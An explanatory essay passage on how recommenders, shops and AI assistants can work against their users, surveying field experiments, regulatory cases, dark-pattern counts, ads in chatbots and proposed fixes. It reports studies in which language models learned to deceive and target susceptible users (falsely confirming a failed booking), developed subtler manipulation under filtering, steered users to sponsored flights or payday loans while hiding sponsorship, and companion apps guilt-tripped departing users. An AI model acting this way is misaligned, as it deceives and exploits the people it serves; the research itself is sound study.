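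*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that covertness is one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. People generally know when someone is trying to persuade them, so they can resist. But few people understand how recommenders work, so most recommenders, including helpful ones, may count as covert.

Comparing the user with her earlier self isn't enough either, because people change without a recommender, and a news app that keeps someone well informed is supposed to change her beliefs. Comparing her with someone who gets random recommendations accounts for some of these changes. But without a recommender, she would probably search for things herself or ask her friends rather than see random recommendations.

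A recommender might satisfy, inform or shift the preferences of someone who likes jazz. It satisfies her preference if it plays her more jazz. It informs her preference if it introduces her to Cuban jazz, which she would always have liked but had never heard. It shifts her preference if months of thirty-second clips leave her bored by the long pieces she used to love. All three can increase her clicks, and the last two can appear in the records as a sudden interest in something new.

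### A campaign that told people to go to bed

The best field evidence on how a recommender's learning can affect people for weeks comes from a campaign meant to reduce late-night use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment run on one of China's largest short-video platforms from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos urging viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform ranked these videos higher for a random 10% of users until one had appeared in the person's feed.

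Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its total use 2.18% higher. After the campaign, its total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, and its late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender new evidence about some users' tastes. The system had rarely shown these users celebrity videos before, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The campaign put one in their feeds, and they responded to it. The system then showed them more related content, even after the boost had ended.

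Changes in the feeds fit this explanation fairly well. Categories that had often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain the most. Games rose from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07% and stayed there for the next eight weeks. However, celebrity videos gained less than games, and most of their gain disappeared after the campaign, which is a little surprising if the system had detected unmet demand for celebrities.

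Users watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. If the videos had instead worked as advertisements and made people want more celebrity content, the increase should have been largest for recommendations related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. They also report that the campaign increased celebrity recommendations most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of them, as their theory predicts, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

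They think the recommender learned what people already wanted and didn't change it. The experiment can't fully establish this, because it recorded only behaviour. A platform could test it by giving both groups the same unpersonalised selection of videos for a day. The groups would watch different videos if their tastes had changed, and much the same ones if only the system's estimates had changed.

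Nobody asked users whether they were glad they watched more. But the experiment shows that a small intervention can have lasting effects by changing what a recommender learns, even if the system does not plan to change users.

### What is known about systems in use

Companies have put long-run learning into real recommenders. In 2019 Minmin Chen, a researcher at Google Brain, described a new YouTube algorithm called Reinforce, designed to keep users on the site longer by broadening their tastes. She said it could "lead the users towards a different state", according to the New Statesman. This is close to what Russell describes, but he worries about recommenders making people more predictable, whereas the stated aim of Reinforce was to broaden their interests. YouTube officials denied that the site's recommendations steered people towards more extreme content, according to *New York Times*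 reporting relayed in Hmm Daily's *Shocking YouTube Defense Makes No Sense* (2019).

Chen's remark shows that engineers saw influencing users as a way to increase viewing, but it doesn't show how much anyone's tastes changed. The later experiment with counterfactual bots can't show this either, because bots have no tastes to change.

All the demonstrations of recommenders learning to change preferences for later reward used simulated users, and the researchers specified how those users could change. The campaign experiment, which involved real users, shows that a recommender's learning can keep use higher for weeks, but it doesn't show that the learning changed what people wanted. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to measure how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice, and the campaign experiment didn't measure it either.

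Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning real users to myopic or long-run recommenders for several months, then comparing what the two groups chose from identical, unpersonalised lists. They could also ask users before and after what they wanted in their feeds. Outside researchers would need the operator's permission, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that operators rarely allow research that might damage their reputation.

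## Does the same conflict arise in shops and AI assistants?

Most of the systems described so far sell their users' attention to advertisers. If this causes the conflict between recommender and user, the conflict should be weak in shops, which earn money from sales, and in AI assistants paid for by subscription. If the conflict arises for any adviser with a stake in the advice, shops and assistants should have it too.

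### How a shop's interests enter its ranking

A shop that only wanted to match people with products would put the product most likely to suit the shopper first. But sellers also pay for *sponsored* places, usually by bidding an amount per click, and many shops sell products under their own brand, on which they keep the full margin and not just a commission. The shop's expected profit from showing a product once is then roughly

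profit = chance of a purchase × earnings per sale + chance of a click × price per click.

Suppose someone searches for a kettle, and three models costing $30 each could take the top place. The numbers are invented.

| Kettle | Chance of a purchase | Shop earns per sale | Shop earns from clicks | Expected profit | Value to the shopper above the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent brand | 6% | $4.50 | – | $0.27 | $10 |
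| Shop's own brand | 5% | $7.00 | – | $0.35 | $8 |
| Sponsored | 3% | $4.50 | $0.15 (10% chance × $1.50) | $0.285 | $5 |

The shop earns least from the kettle the shopper would like best. It gains 8 cents by showing its own brand first, and a shopper who buys that kettle instead of the independent one loses $2. If she scrolls down to the independent one, she loses only a few seconds. The formula also leaves out what the shop loses if a disappointed customer goes elsewhere next time.

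There is a reasonable case for sponsored places. A seller whose kettle people like turns more clicks into sales, so it can afford to bid more. Sponsored places also give good new products a chance to be seen before they have any sales history. But sellers pay for the clicks, which gives them a reason to charge more. Three in ten clicks on the sponsored kettle lead to a purchase, so its seller spends $5 on advertising per sale.

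In its 2023 complaint against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that founder Jeff Bezos had told executives to accept more irrelevant advertisements in search results because the ads earned more than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. Amazon disputes the case. If the allegation is true, the conflict exists in a business that doesn't depend on keeping people scrolling, though advertising still causes it.

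### Amazon's own brands and its default seller

A shop's own brands are a better test, because the shop would have a reason to favour them even if it sold no advertising. For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (2023), the economists Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay asked a panel of shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded their searches and the results Amazon showed them.

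Amazon's own brands ranked high, and Farronato and colleagues found that they ranked higher than rival products that were similar on the characteristics the researchers could observe. They made this comparison because Amazon's brands might be cheaper or better rated than their rivals, in which case a ranking that served only the shopper would also put them near the top. The advantage over similar products was 30% to 60% as large as the one that sponsored products got.

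This doesn't fully rule out the innocent explanation. Amazon can see how often customers return a product or buy it again, but outsiders can't. Ranking an own-brand battery highly also does shoppers little harm if it is as good as the others. As the Expedia research suggested, a ranking that favours the shop can be close to the best one for customers.

Amazon's choice of default seller raises the same issue. When several sellers offer an identical product, Amazon assigns the main purchase button, in what sellers call the Buy Box, to one of them. Most shoppers never look at the other offers. Amazon could favour its own retail business, or sellers that pay to use its warehouses. But it could also have good reason to choose these sellers, because an item from its own warehouse may arrive sooner and more reliably.

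In 2022 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's criteria for choosing the default offer unduly favoured its own retail business and sellers that used its delivery services. Amazon disagreed, but it promised to treat all sellers equally when choosing the default and to show a second offer when one differed enough in price or delivery. Because the case ended with these commitments rather than a ruling, it produced no public estimate of how often the default had cost shoppers money.

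### Counts of dark patterns

Shops can also influence purchases through page design, using dark patterns such as countdown timers and low-stock warnings. In the best-known count of these designs, from 2019, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues used software to search the text of about 53,000 product pages on roughly 11,000 shopping sites. They found 1,818 examples on 1,254 sites, about 11% of those searched. On 183 sites the messages were deceptive. Some of these sites, for instance, used a randomly generated number to tell shoppers how many people were looking at an item.

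Later counts are much higher. European consumer authorities checked 399 online shops for three kinds of dark pattern and found at least one on 148 of them, according to results the European Commission published in 2023. A 2022 study for the Commission had found dark patterns on 97% of popular websites and apps. When the Commission proposed its Digital Fairness Act in November 2026, it said that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps contained manipulative marketing, and that such practices cost EU consumers an estimated €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie. That is about €23 per inhabitant. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal* lists the groundwork for the law but doesn't include the 80% figure, so it is hard to tell which designs the Commission counted.

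These figures don't show that dark patterns became eight times as common after 2019, because Mathur and colleagues' crawler could detect only patterns in text and visited thousands of small shops as well as popular ones. A researcher who looks for more kinds of design on bigger sites will find more dark patterns. As the list of designs grows, the share of sites with at least one approaches 100%.

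None of the counts measures harm to shoppers. For any one design, the number of people harmed is

people who see it × share whose choice it changes × share of those who end up worse off.

Suppose a big shop shows a fake countdown to 10 million people and changes what one in a thousand of them buys, or 10,000 purchases. A small shop hides a subscription in its checkout, and 20% of its 10,000 customers, or 2,000 people, sign up without meaning to. A count of sites that use such tricks would include each shop once. It would also leave out how buyers feel afterwards. Most people who hurried because of the countdown might be content with what they bought, while nearly everyone with the hidden subscription would want their money back.

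Experiments can measure how often a design changes people's decisions. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. With a neutral design, 11.3% accepted. Mild dark patterns raised this to 25.8%, and aggressive ones to 41.9%. The aggressive version therefore changed about 31 decisions in every hundred, but we can't apply that figure to other cases, such as a countdown timer on a shoe site.

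### Assistants trained on approval

Conversational assistants can work against their users even when nobody is selling anything. Developers train them partly on human feedback, asking people to rate answers or press a thumbs-up button and then adjusting the model to produce answers that get better ratings. Approval seems a better proxy for helpfulness than watch time, because the user gives it deliberately, but people sometimes approve of answers that do them no good.

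Suppose a user shows an AI assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply has a 60% chance of a thumbs-up and a flattering one has 75%, so training on thumbs-up ratings will favour flattery. A year later, though, the user would rate the honest reply 8 out of 10 and the flattering one 2.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish two ways a language model can learn to manipulate people without its designers intending it. It can imitate the manipulative writing in its training data, or feedback training can reinforce manipulation that gets good ratings.

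In the 2024 paper *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users in settings such as therapy and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate users, for instance by telling them that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

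Suppose a manipulative reply gets a 90% approval rate from susceptible users and 10% from everyone else, while an honest reply gets 50% from both. Training for approval would then favor manipulating susceptible users and giving everyone else honest replies.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6% |
| Be honest with everyone | 50% |
| Manipulate only susceptible users | 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 50% = 50.8% |

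The gain from targeting is less than one percentage point, but training still rewards it. The targeting would also be easy to miss, because a tester who read 50 conversations with randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user.

Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out manipulative conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target susceptible users if it can identify them from a conversation. Because all the users were simulated, it doesn't show how many real people are susceptible or whether any company's assistant targets them.

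A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they said, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the update had done well in automated evaluations and users in a small trial had seemed to like it.

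ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time, so the flattery can't have been a way of selling users' attention to advertisers. The episode fits the view that the problem is what operators measure, and OpenAI's quick withdrawal is some evidence against the view that companies won't correct a profitable mistake. But the flattery was so obvious that people mocked it publicly. A subtler version that users liked would have been harder to detect and given OpenAI less reason to act.

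### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined what these apps do when someone tries to leave. Julian De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 responses that the most-downloaded apps gave to goodbyes. In 37% of the responses, the app used one of six tactics to keep the person talking, such as making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or holding them back in role-play. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, used none of these tactics.

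The researchers then reproduced these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The tactics raised engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment.

This is closer to an adversarial interaction than most of what studies of feeds have found. A person who says goodbye has stated what she wants, so researchers don't need to infer it, and the app gains a longer conversation. But a few extra messages are a small loss, and some people may have been glad that the app made them curious. The 37% is a share of goodbyes that the researchers scripted, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet these tactics.

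It isn't clear whether anyone designed the apps to respond like this. A model trained on novels and chat logs might imitate the clinging farewells common among lonely characters. If the operator then selected models by conversation length, it would have kept the behavior. These farewells may not benefit the operator for long, because in the experiments manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

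### Advertising in chat assistants

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026. They first appeared in the United States for adults on the free and cheapest paid plans, then reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand after 26 March, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) lists earlier advertising in Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026) reports that Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans to put advertisements in its Gemini app.

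OpenAI has promised that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI also says that advertisers can't see people's conversations, that it won't show ads to users it knows or predicts to be under 18, and that ads can't appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and found that those representing people with lower incomes were more likely to receive advertisements, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Their audit also confirmed that ChatGPT puts advertisements below its answer and separate from it, as Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads for Agents*. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, found the same placement after entering more than 50,000 commercial prompts. Advertisements appeared on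 25.94% of them, compared with 29.45% for Google's AI Mode, according to Search Engine Land.

About one advertisement in seven was unrelated to the prompt. Since each answer carried at most one advertisement, an irrelevant one appeared on about 3.7% of commercial prompts. Irrelevant advertisements are a nuisance, but they are unlikely to have shaped the answer.

The separation is useful because people are bad at noticing advertising inside an answer. Pouryousef and colleagues report that users often fail to recognise it even when the answer discloses it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a model to include advertisements lowered its scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%, so users wouldn't detect the advertising from a drop in quality either.

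It is harder to check whether advertisers influence the answer itself. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports that ChatGPT's answer cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of placements, compared with 11.53% for AI Mode. The low figure is mildly reassuring, but to show influence or rule it out, researchers would have to know how often ChatGPT cites the same companies when they aren't advertising. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* argues that users can't find out whether a company has subtly adjusted a model to favour some products, because they can't see how it was trained.

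OpenAI could keep its promise and still face the same conflict as feeds, because a free user who asks one more question may see another advertisement. CIPPIC calls advertisers a "second customer" and predicts that developers will stop optimising the tool for its users' needs. Nobody has yet measured whether advertising has made ChatGPT's conversations longer or harder to leave.

Some designs for AI assistants put advertising in the answer itself. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) proposes a system that approximately maximises "social welfare", which it defines as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform. This definition leaves out users, so an advertisement that brought advertisers and the platform $3 but led the user to waste $5 would count as an improvement.

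### What models do when their operator has sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested how 23 language models respond when an operator asks them to favour its sponsors. Each model acted as a travel-booking assistant. The system prompt, the operator's standing instruction, encouraged the model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. When the user asked for a flight, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a cheaper one from another airline.

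Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the dearer flight more than half the time.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% |

In a replication, the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. Taking the midpoints, the user would pay $750 more for the sponsored flight. At a 20% commission, the highest rate Wu and colleagues tried, the operator would earn $270, just over a third of the user's loss.

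Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth to find out what drives the models' choices. They fitted this equation to each model's recommendations:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / user's wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored price.

α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsor, β is how much it responds to the cost to the user, and γ is how much it responds to the operator's commission. For most models α was substantial, and β mattered more consistently than γ. Most models favoured the sponsor because the operator had hinted that they should, and the amount of money at stake had little effect. A feed that maximises advertising revenue would instead choose what to recommend by how much revenue it would bring in.

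Models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight to users from privileged backgrounds 64% of the time, and to disadvantaged users 49% of the time. That difference may be reasonable, since $750 matters less to someone with more money. But even when users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one in 21% of cases.

In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, but models often brought up the sponsored flight. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight. When models mentioned the sponsored flight, however, they did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they concealed the price 21% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, which recommended sponsors least among the models in the table, almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

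In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objects that the study shows only that language models follow instructions, and that the cheapest flight isn't always the best. The point about price is fair for a single traveller who likes a certain airline, but it can't explain the overall result, because Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random in each trial. The point about instructions is stronger, because the tests show what an assistant would do if an operator asked it to favour sponsors, but give no evidence that ChatGPT or any other deployed assistant receives such requests.

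But following instructions doesn't fully explain the models' recommendations. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many still recommended the sponsored flight fairly often, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often did so more than 90% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended reasoning, recommended it less whichever side it was told to favour.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments with ten openly available models and two older ones from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0%. So the models could compare the flights fairly, and the people most likely to overpay would be those who didn't think to ask for a table.

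When the sponsors were payday lenders and the user described being in financial distress, the open models promoted a payday loan in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues counted any mention of a lender or a payday loan as promotion, even a warning against one, but a manual check suggested that this inflated the count by less than 2%. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-5.1, a newer model, recommended predatory loans 71% of the time.

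Rates like these depend heavily on technical details. Maier and colleagues used a language model to classify the replies, but at first they gave it too little room to finish its reasoning. The measured sponsored rate was 4.7%, instead of the roughly 65% they expected from the original study. A company that wanted to show its assistant was safe could make the same mistake without noticing.

### Agents that buy for their users

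An assistant that only gives advice leaves the decision to the user. Genasci Smith, Wu and King explain that a user gives an *agent* a goal and the software chooses the steps. Someone might ask an agent to buy a kettle for under $40 and never see the options it chose from. If agents weren't swayed by sponsored labels or countdown timers, they could protect shoppers from much of what this section has described.

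The evidence so far is mixed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) is one of two studies in which, according to Pouryousef and colleagues, a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, as it would a wary shopper. But an item's position in the list and promotional wording also changed agents' choices. According to another study, the label puts agents off less when the system prompt says they work for a booking platform.

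Agents also respond to nudges. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operated websites through their visual interface, and found them highly susceptible. More reasoning changed which kinds of nudge worked but didn't remove the effect. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that weak cues which barely affect people can have large effects on language models, both good and bad. A shop could therefore find it easier to manipulate a thousand identical agents than a thousand different shoppers, because a trick that works on one agent will probably work on the rest.

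Advertising aimed at agents already exists, though it is rare. Agents often get information by calling outside services through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues examined 101,363 openly accessible services of this kind and found evidence of advertising in 579 (0.57%). Of the 6,499 advertisements they examined, 9.3% carried an explicit sponsored label, and 64.9% of the links hid where they led. An agent can't discount an advertisement it doesn't recognise, and even if it sees a sponsored label, it may leave the label out of its answer to the user.

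Most of the advertisements whose origin Pouryousef and colleagues could identify were affiliate links, which pay the service a commission if the user buys. Such a link doesn't necessarily distort the advice, since a service can add one to a product it would have listed anyway. Only 197 advertisements, on nine services, were clearly sponsored items, which can change what the agent sees first. The real figures could be higher, because more than 150,000 other services required a login and the researchers couldn't test them.

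### From test results to rates in use

To turn the flight experiments into a rate for real assistants, we would need three numbers:

share of advice that works against the user = share given under an instruction to favour sponsors × how often the model complies × how often the user would have preferred the alternative.

How often AI assistants work against users depends partly on how often they are told to favor a sponsor and how often they comply. Only compliance has been measured. In Maier and colleagues' tests, it was about half for many models and close to 100% for payday loans. The share of purchase advice given under such instructions is zero for ChatGPT if OpenAI keeps its promise, and could be high for a travel site's own assistant. If that share were 5% across all purchase advice, models complied 47% of the time, and nine in ten users preferred the cheaper flight, about 2% of purchase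 advice would work against the user.

The best-supported rate for products in use comes from companion apps, which responded to 37% of scripted goodbyes with pressure to stay. For shops, estimates of how many use dark patterns range from 11% of sites in 2019 to over 80% of popular sites and apps in 2026. Amazon's own brands had an advantage in its search results about a third to three-fifths as large as that of paid placements. None of these studies counted how many people ended up with something they would not have chosen on reflection.

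## Can the conflict be corrected?

Most of the travel assistants that favoured sponsored flights did so because their operator had hinted that they should, and the operator can remove that hint. Feeds are harder to correct because their behaviour, such as showing people arguments at midnight, comes from what the operator rewards and not from an instruction it could remove. Operators can change that reward or give users more say over it, and courts and regulators have begun to press them to do both.

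### Asking people and ranking by their answers

The simplest way to learn whether people are glad they saw a post is to ask them. Platforms put a question about a single item, such as "Is this post worth your time?", to a small random sample of users. Since they can't ask everyone about everything, they train a model to predict the answers and add the prediction to the ranking:

score = engagement score + weight × predicted answer.

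Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using such surveys. A small share of users produces most of the clicks, so a system trained on clicks learns mostly from those users. Surveying a random sample also corrects this bias.

Predicting the answers is difficult. In the two-clip example, the arguments led by 4.25 engagement points, but the user would rate the guitar lesson 6 points higher the next morning. If the operator could predict those ratings perfectly, any weight above about 0.71 would put the lesson first. But one platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A model that weak is most accurate when its predictions stay close to the average. Where two real answers differ by 6 points, its predictions will differ on average by about 6 × 0.2², or 0.24 points, so the weight would have to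 be around 18 to put the lesson first. Some models do better, and the same model can predict answers well for content about cats and badly for content about politics.

Even weak predictions of users' survey answers have improved feeds. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by its predictions of whether users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In January 2026, Meta's engineers reported that a model trained on surveys about Facebook's short videos had raised both users' ratings and their total engagement. That is the company's own account, but it suggests that operators don't always have to choose between higher ratings and more engagement.

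The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. Several platforms found that people rarely give a post fewer than four points out of five, which explains why one YouTube survey ran from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". "Worth your time" is also a low standard. An operator can try different questions until it gets the answers it wants, and former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. In that case the purpose was to justify showing less of something harmful, but an operator could also choose the question whose answers would cost it least to act on.

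*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) asked Twitter users about their values, re-ranked posts from their own engagement-based feeds to match, and showed them the top twenty beside Twitter's top twenty. The two feeds differed substantially. The comparison shows that an operator could add a correction like this to its existing ranking without rebuilding it, but not whether people would use the resulting feed more or less.

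### Scoring posts for quality

Platforms also give items a *quality score*, which is the same for every viewer. Paid raters, a trained model or a simple rule might mark a post down as clickbait, spam or copied material. These scores matter because engagement is often a poor guide to quality. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

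One promising signal of a post's quality is who engages with it, rather than how many people do. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from across the political spectrum were much better than those that appealed to one side. Similarly, Twitter's community notes, which users write to correct misleading posts, need support from people who usually disagree with each other.

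The known losses in engagement are small. Engagement fell by half a per cent or less in YouTube's test with tabloid-style videos and Facebook's with clickbait, and both losses later reversed. Workshop participants generally believed that quality scores bring people back in the long run, and several platforms said the same of at least one of their survey models. However, Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for the claim about surveys, and platforms have little reason to publicise the models that failed.

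Better feeds have not made people measurably happier. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its "meaningful social interactions" change and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it. The share of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the service rose by only 0.5%. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures like well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Feeds may matter less to people's lives than critics think, but an average can also hide effects on a vulnerable minority. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 paper on a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce unhealthy viewing among the most exposed 5% of users, which seems a more sensible target than the average.

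### Rewarding return visits

An operator could instead keep relying on behaviour but use the kinds that reveal more about what users value. In the model of two selves, the deliberate self decides whether to open the app. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes inferring an item's value from whether people come back after seeing it.

People also come back on impulse, so the method has to separate the two motives. It assumes that the pull of a cheap thrill fades quickly, while the benefit of something useful lasts. Each item a person has seen adds two amounts to her current rate of visits:

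extra visits per day = *g* × (fast fade) + *u* × (slow fade).

Here *g* is the item's immediate gratification and *u* is its lasting usefulness. Suppose the first fades over about a day and the second over about a month. (Strictly, each shrinks to 37% of its starting size in that time.) With invented numbers, the two clips might look like this:

| | Arguments | Guitar lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Gratification (*g*), visits per day | 0.30 | 0.05 |
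| Usefulness (*u*), visits per day | 0 | 0.03 |
| Extra visits in the first day | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Extra visits in all | 0.30 | 0.95 |

After one day the arguments lead by three to one. The lesson overtakes them after roughly ten days and eventually leads by about the same margin. An operator that tested the two clips for only a week would choose the wrong one, even though it was counting the right thing.

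Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues prove that, with enough data, an operator can use the timing of people's visits to work out how much habit and value each contribute. Their method assumes that the effect of habit fades quickly and the effect of value fades slowly. They tested it only on simulated users, who were built to fit that assumption. Real habits can last for weeks, as the *Digital Addiction* experiment showed, so a slow fade may reflect habit as well as value. Students who stay on TikTok because everyone else is there also return every day, and the method would count that as value.

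*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) gives another reason why an operator might profit from shorter sessions. In its model, a person's use of a service naturally becomes less frequent, and it increases only when she gets enough out of the service to outweigh that decline. Long use wears down her interest, so an operator that wants her back next month should sometimes suggest a break. This fits the result of Facebook's year-long experiment with fewer notifications.

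At least one large service already rewards its recommender for return visits. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai et al., 2023) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou trained its recommender to shorten the gaps between people's sessions, and reports lasting gains in return visits and daily users. This change can therefore be good for the business, but these gains don't show whether users were glad to be back. Long-run objectives like this one also give a system an incentive to change what people want.

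### Buttons that tell the system to stop

The user in the example could also tell the app that she doesn't want any more arguments. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested whether this works on YouTube. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a recommendation. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals, or none, depending on the person's randomly assigned group. Mozilla counted how often YouTube recommended similar videos afterward.

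| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. This is a fair point when the topic is news, but less so when someone is trying to avoid videos on dieting.

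A later test, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result. Liu, Wu and Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best. On average, it removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page, but it had little effect on the suggestions beside each video.

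The accounts pressed the button repeatedly and did nothing to contradict it. Mozilla's volunteers were real people who kept watching YouTube, perhaps including some videos they had said they didn't want. That probably explains much of the difference in results, though the two tests also measured success differently. If so, the button works when users also resist the unwanted videos, but it fails those who keep watching them on impulse and need it most.

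Few people use such controls anyway. Liu and colleagues found that 44% of the American YouTube users they surveyed didn't know the "Not interested" button existed, and most platforms at the workshop said at most a few per cent of their users use any control other than following accounts. If 3% of users press a button that prevents 43% of their unwanted recommendations, and those users are otherwise typical, the platform's total number of unwanted recommendations falls by 1.3%.

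An operator can make a rarely used button more useful by learning from the few people who press it. Facebook found in 2022 that negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones. It still used signals such as clicks on the small X in a post's corner to train a model that predicted who would dislike a post, and it included the prediction in everyone's ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. However, people may press the button strategically. A 2019 study found that some Twitter users reported posts to benefit their own accounts or causes, and some platforms now limit how much such signals count.

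Language models may make controls more flexible, since a user could write that she wants fewer arguments and more guitar. Participants in the workshop doubted that people who won't press a button would write whole sentences. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tries to address this by interviewing people about what they want before building the feed, so that they don't have to think of everything themselves. But an interview takes more effort than pressing a button, and people who open the app out of habit may be the least likely to complete one.

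### Suing over the design

These corrections are voluntary, so an operator can drop any that hurts its business too much, as the engagement limit on Anna Stepanov's proposal at Facebook showed. Lawsuits can make inaction expensive. The first obstacle to such suits in the United States is Section 230, part of a 1996 law, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. Lawyers for K.G.M., the young woman who sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles, got past it by suing over the design of the services rather than any post. The trial judge accepted that the case concerned "product design and other non-speech issues", according to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026).

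The jury found both companies negligent in March 2026 and awarded a total of $6 million. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and YouTube has appealed. The damages compensate one person and don't require either company to change its product. In 2020, Facebook took in that much revenue in under 40 minutes, on average. The verdict matters more for what it implies about similar lawsuits, since a thousand awards of the same size would total $6 billion.

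In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection laws. On 6 August, after a second phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treating the harm. Together the two awards equal about four days of Facebook's 2020 revenue.

### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

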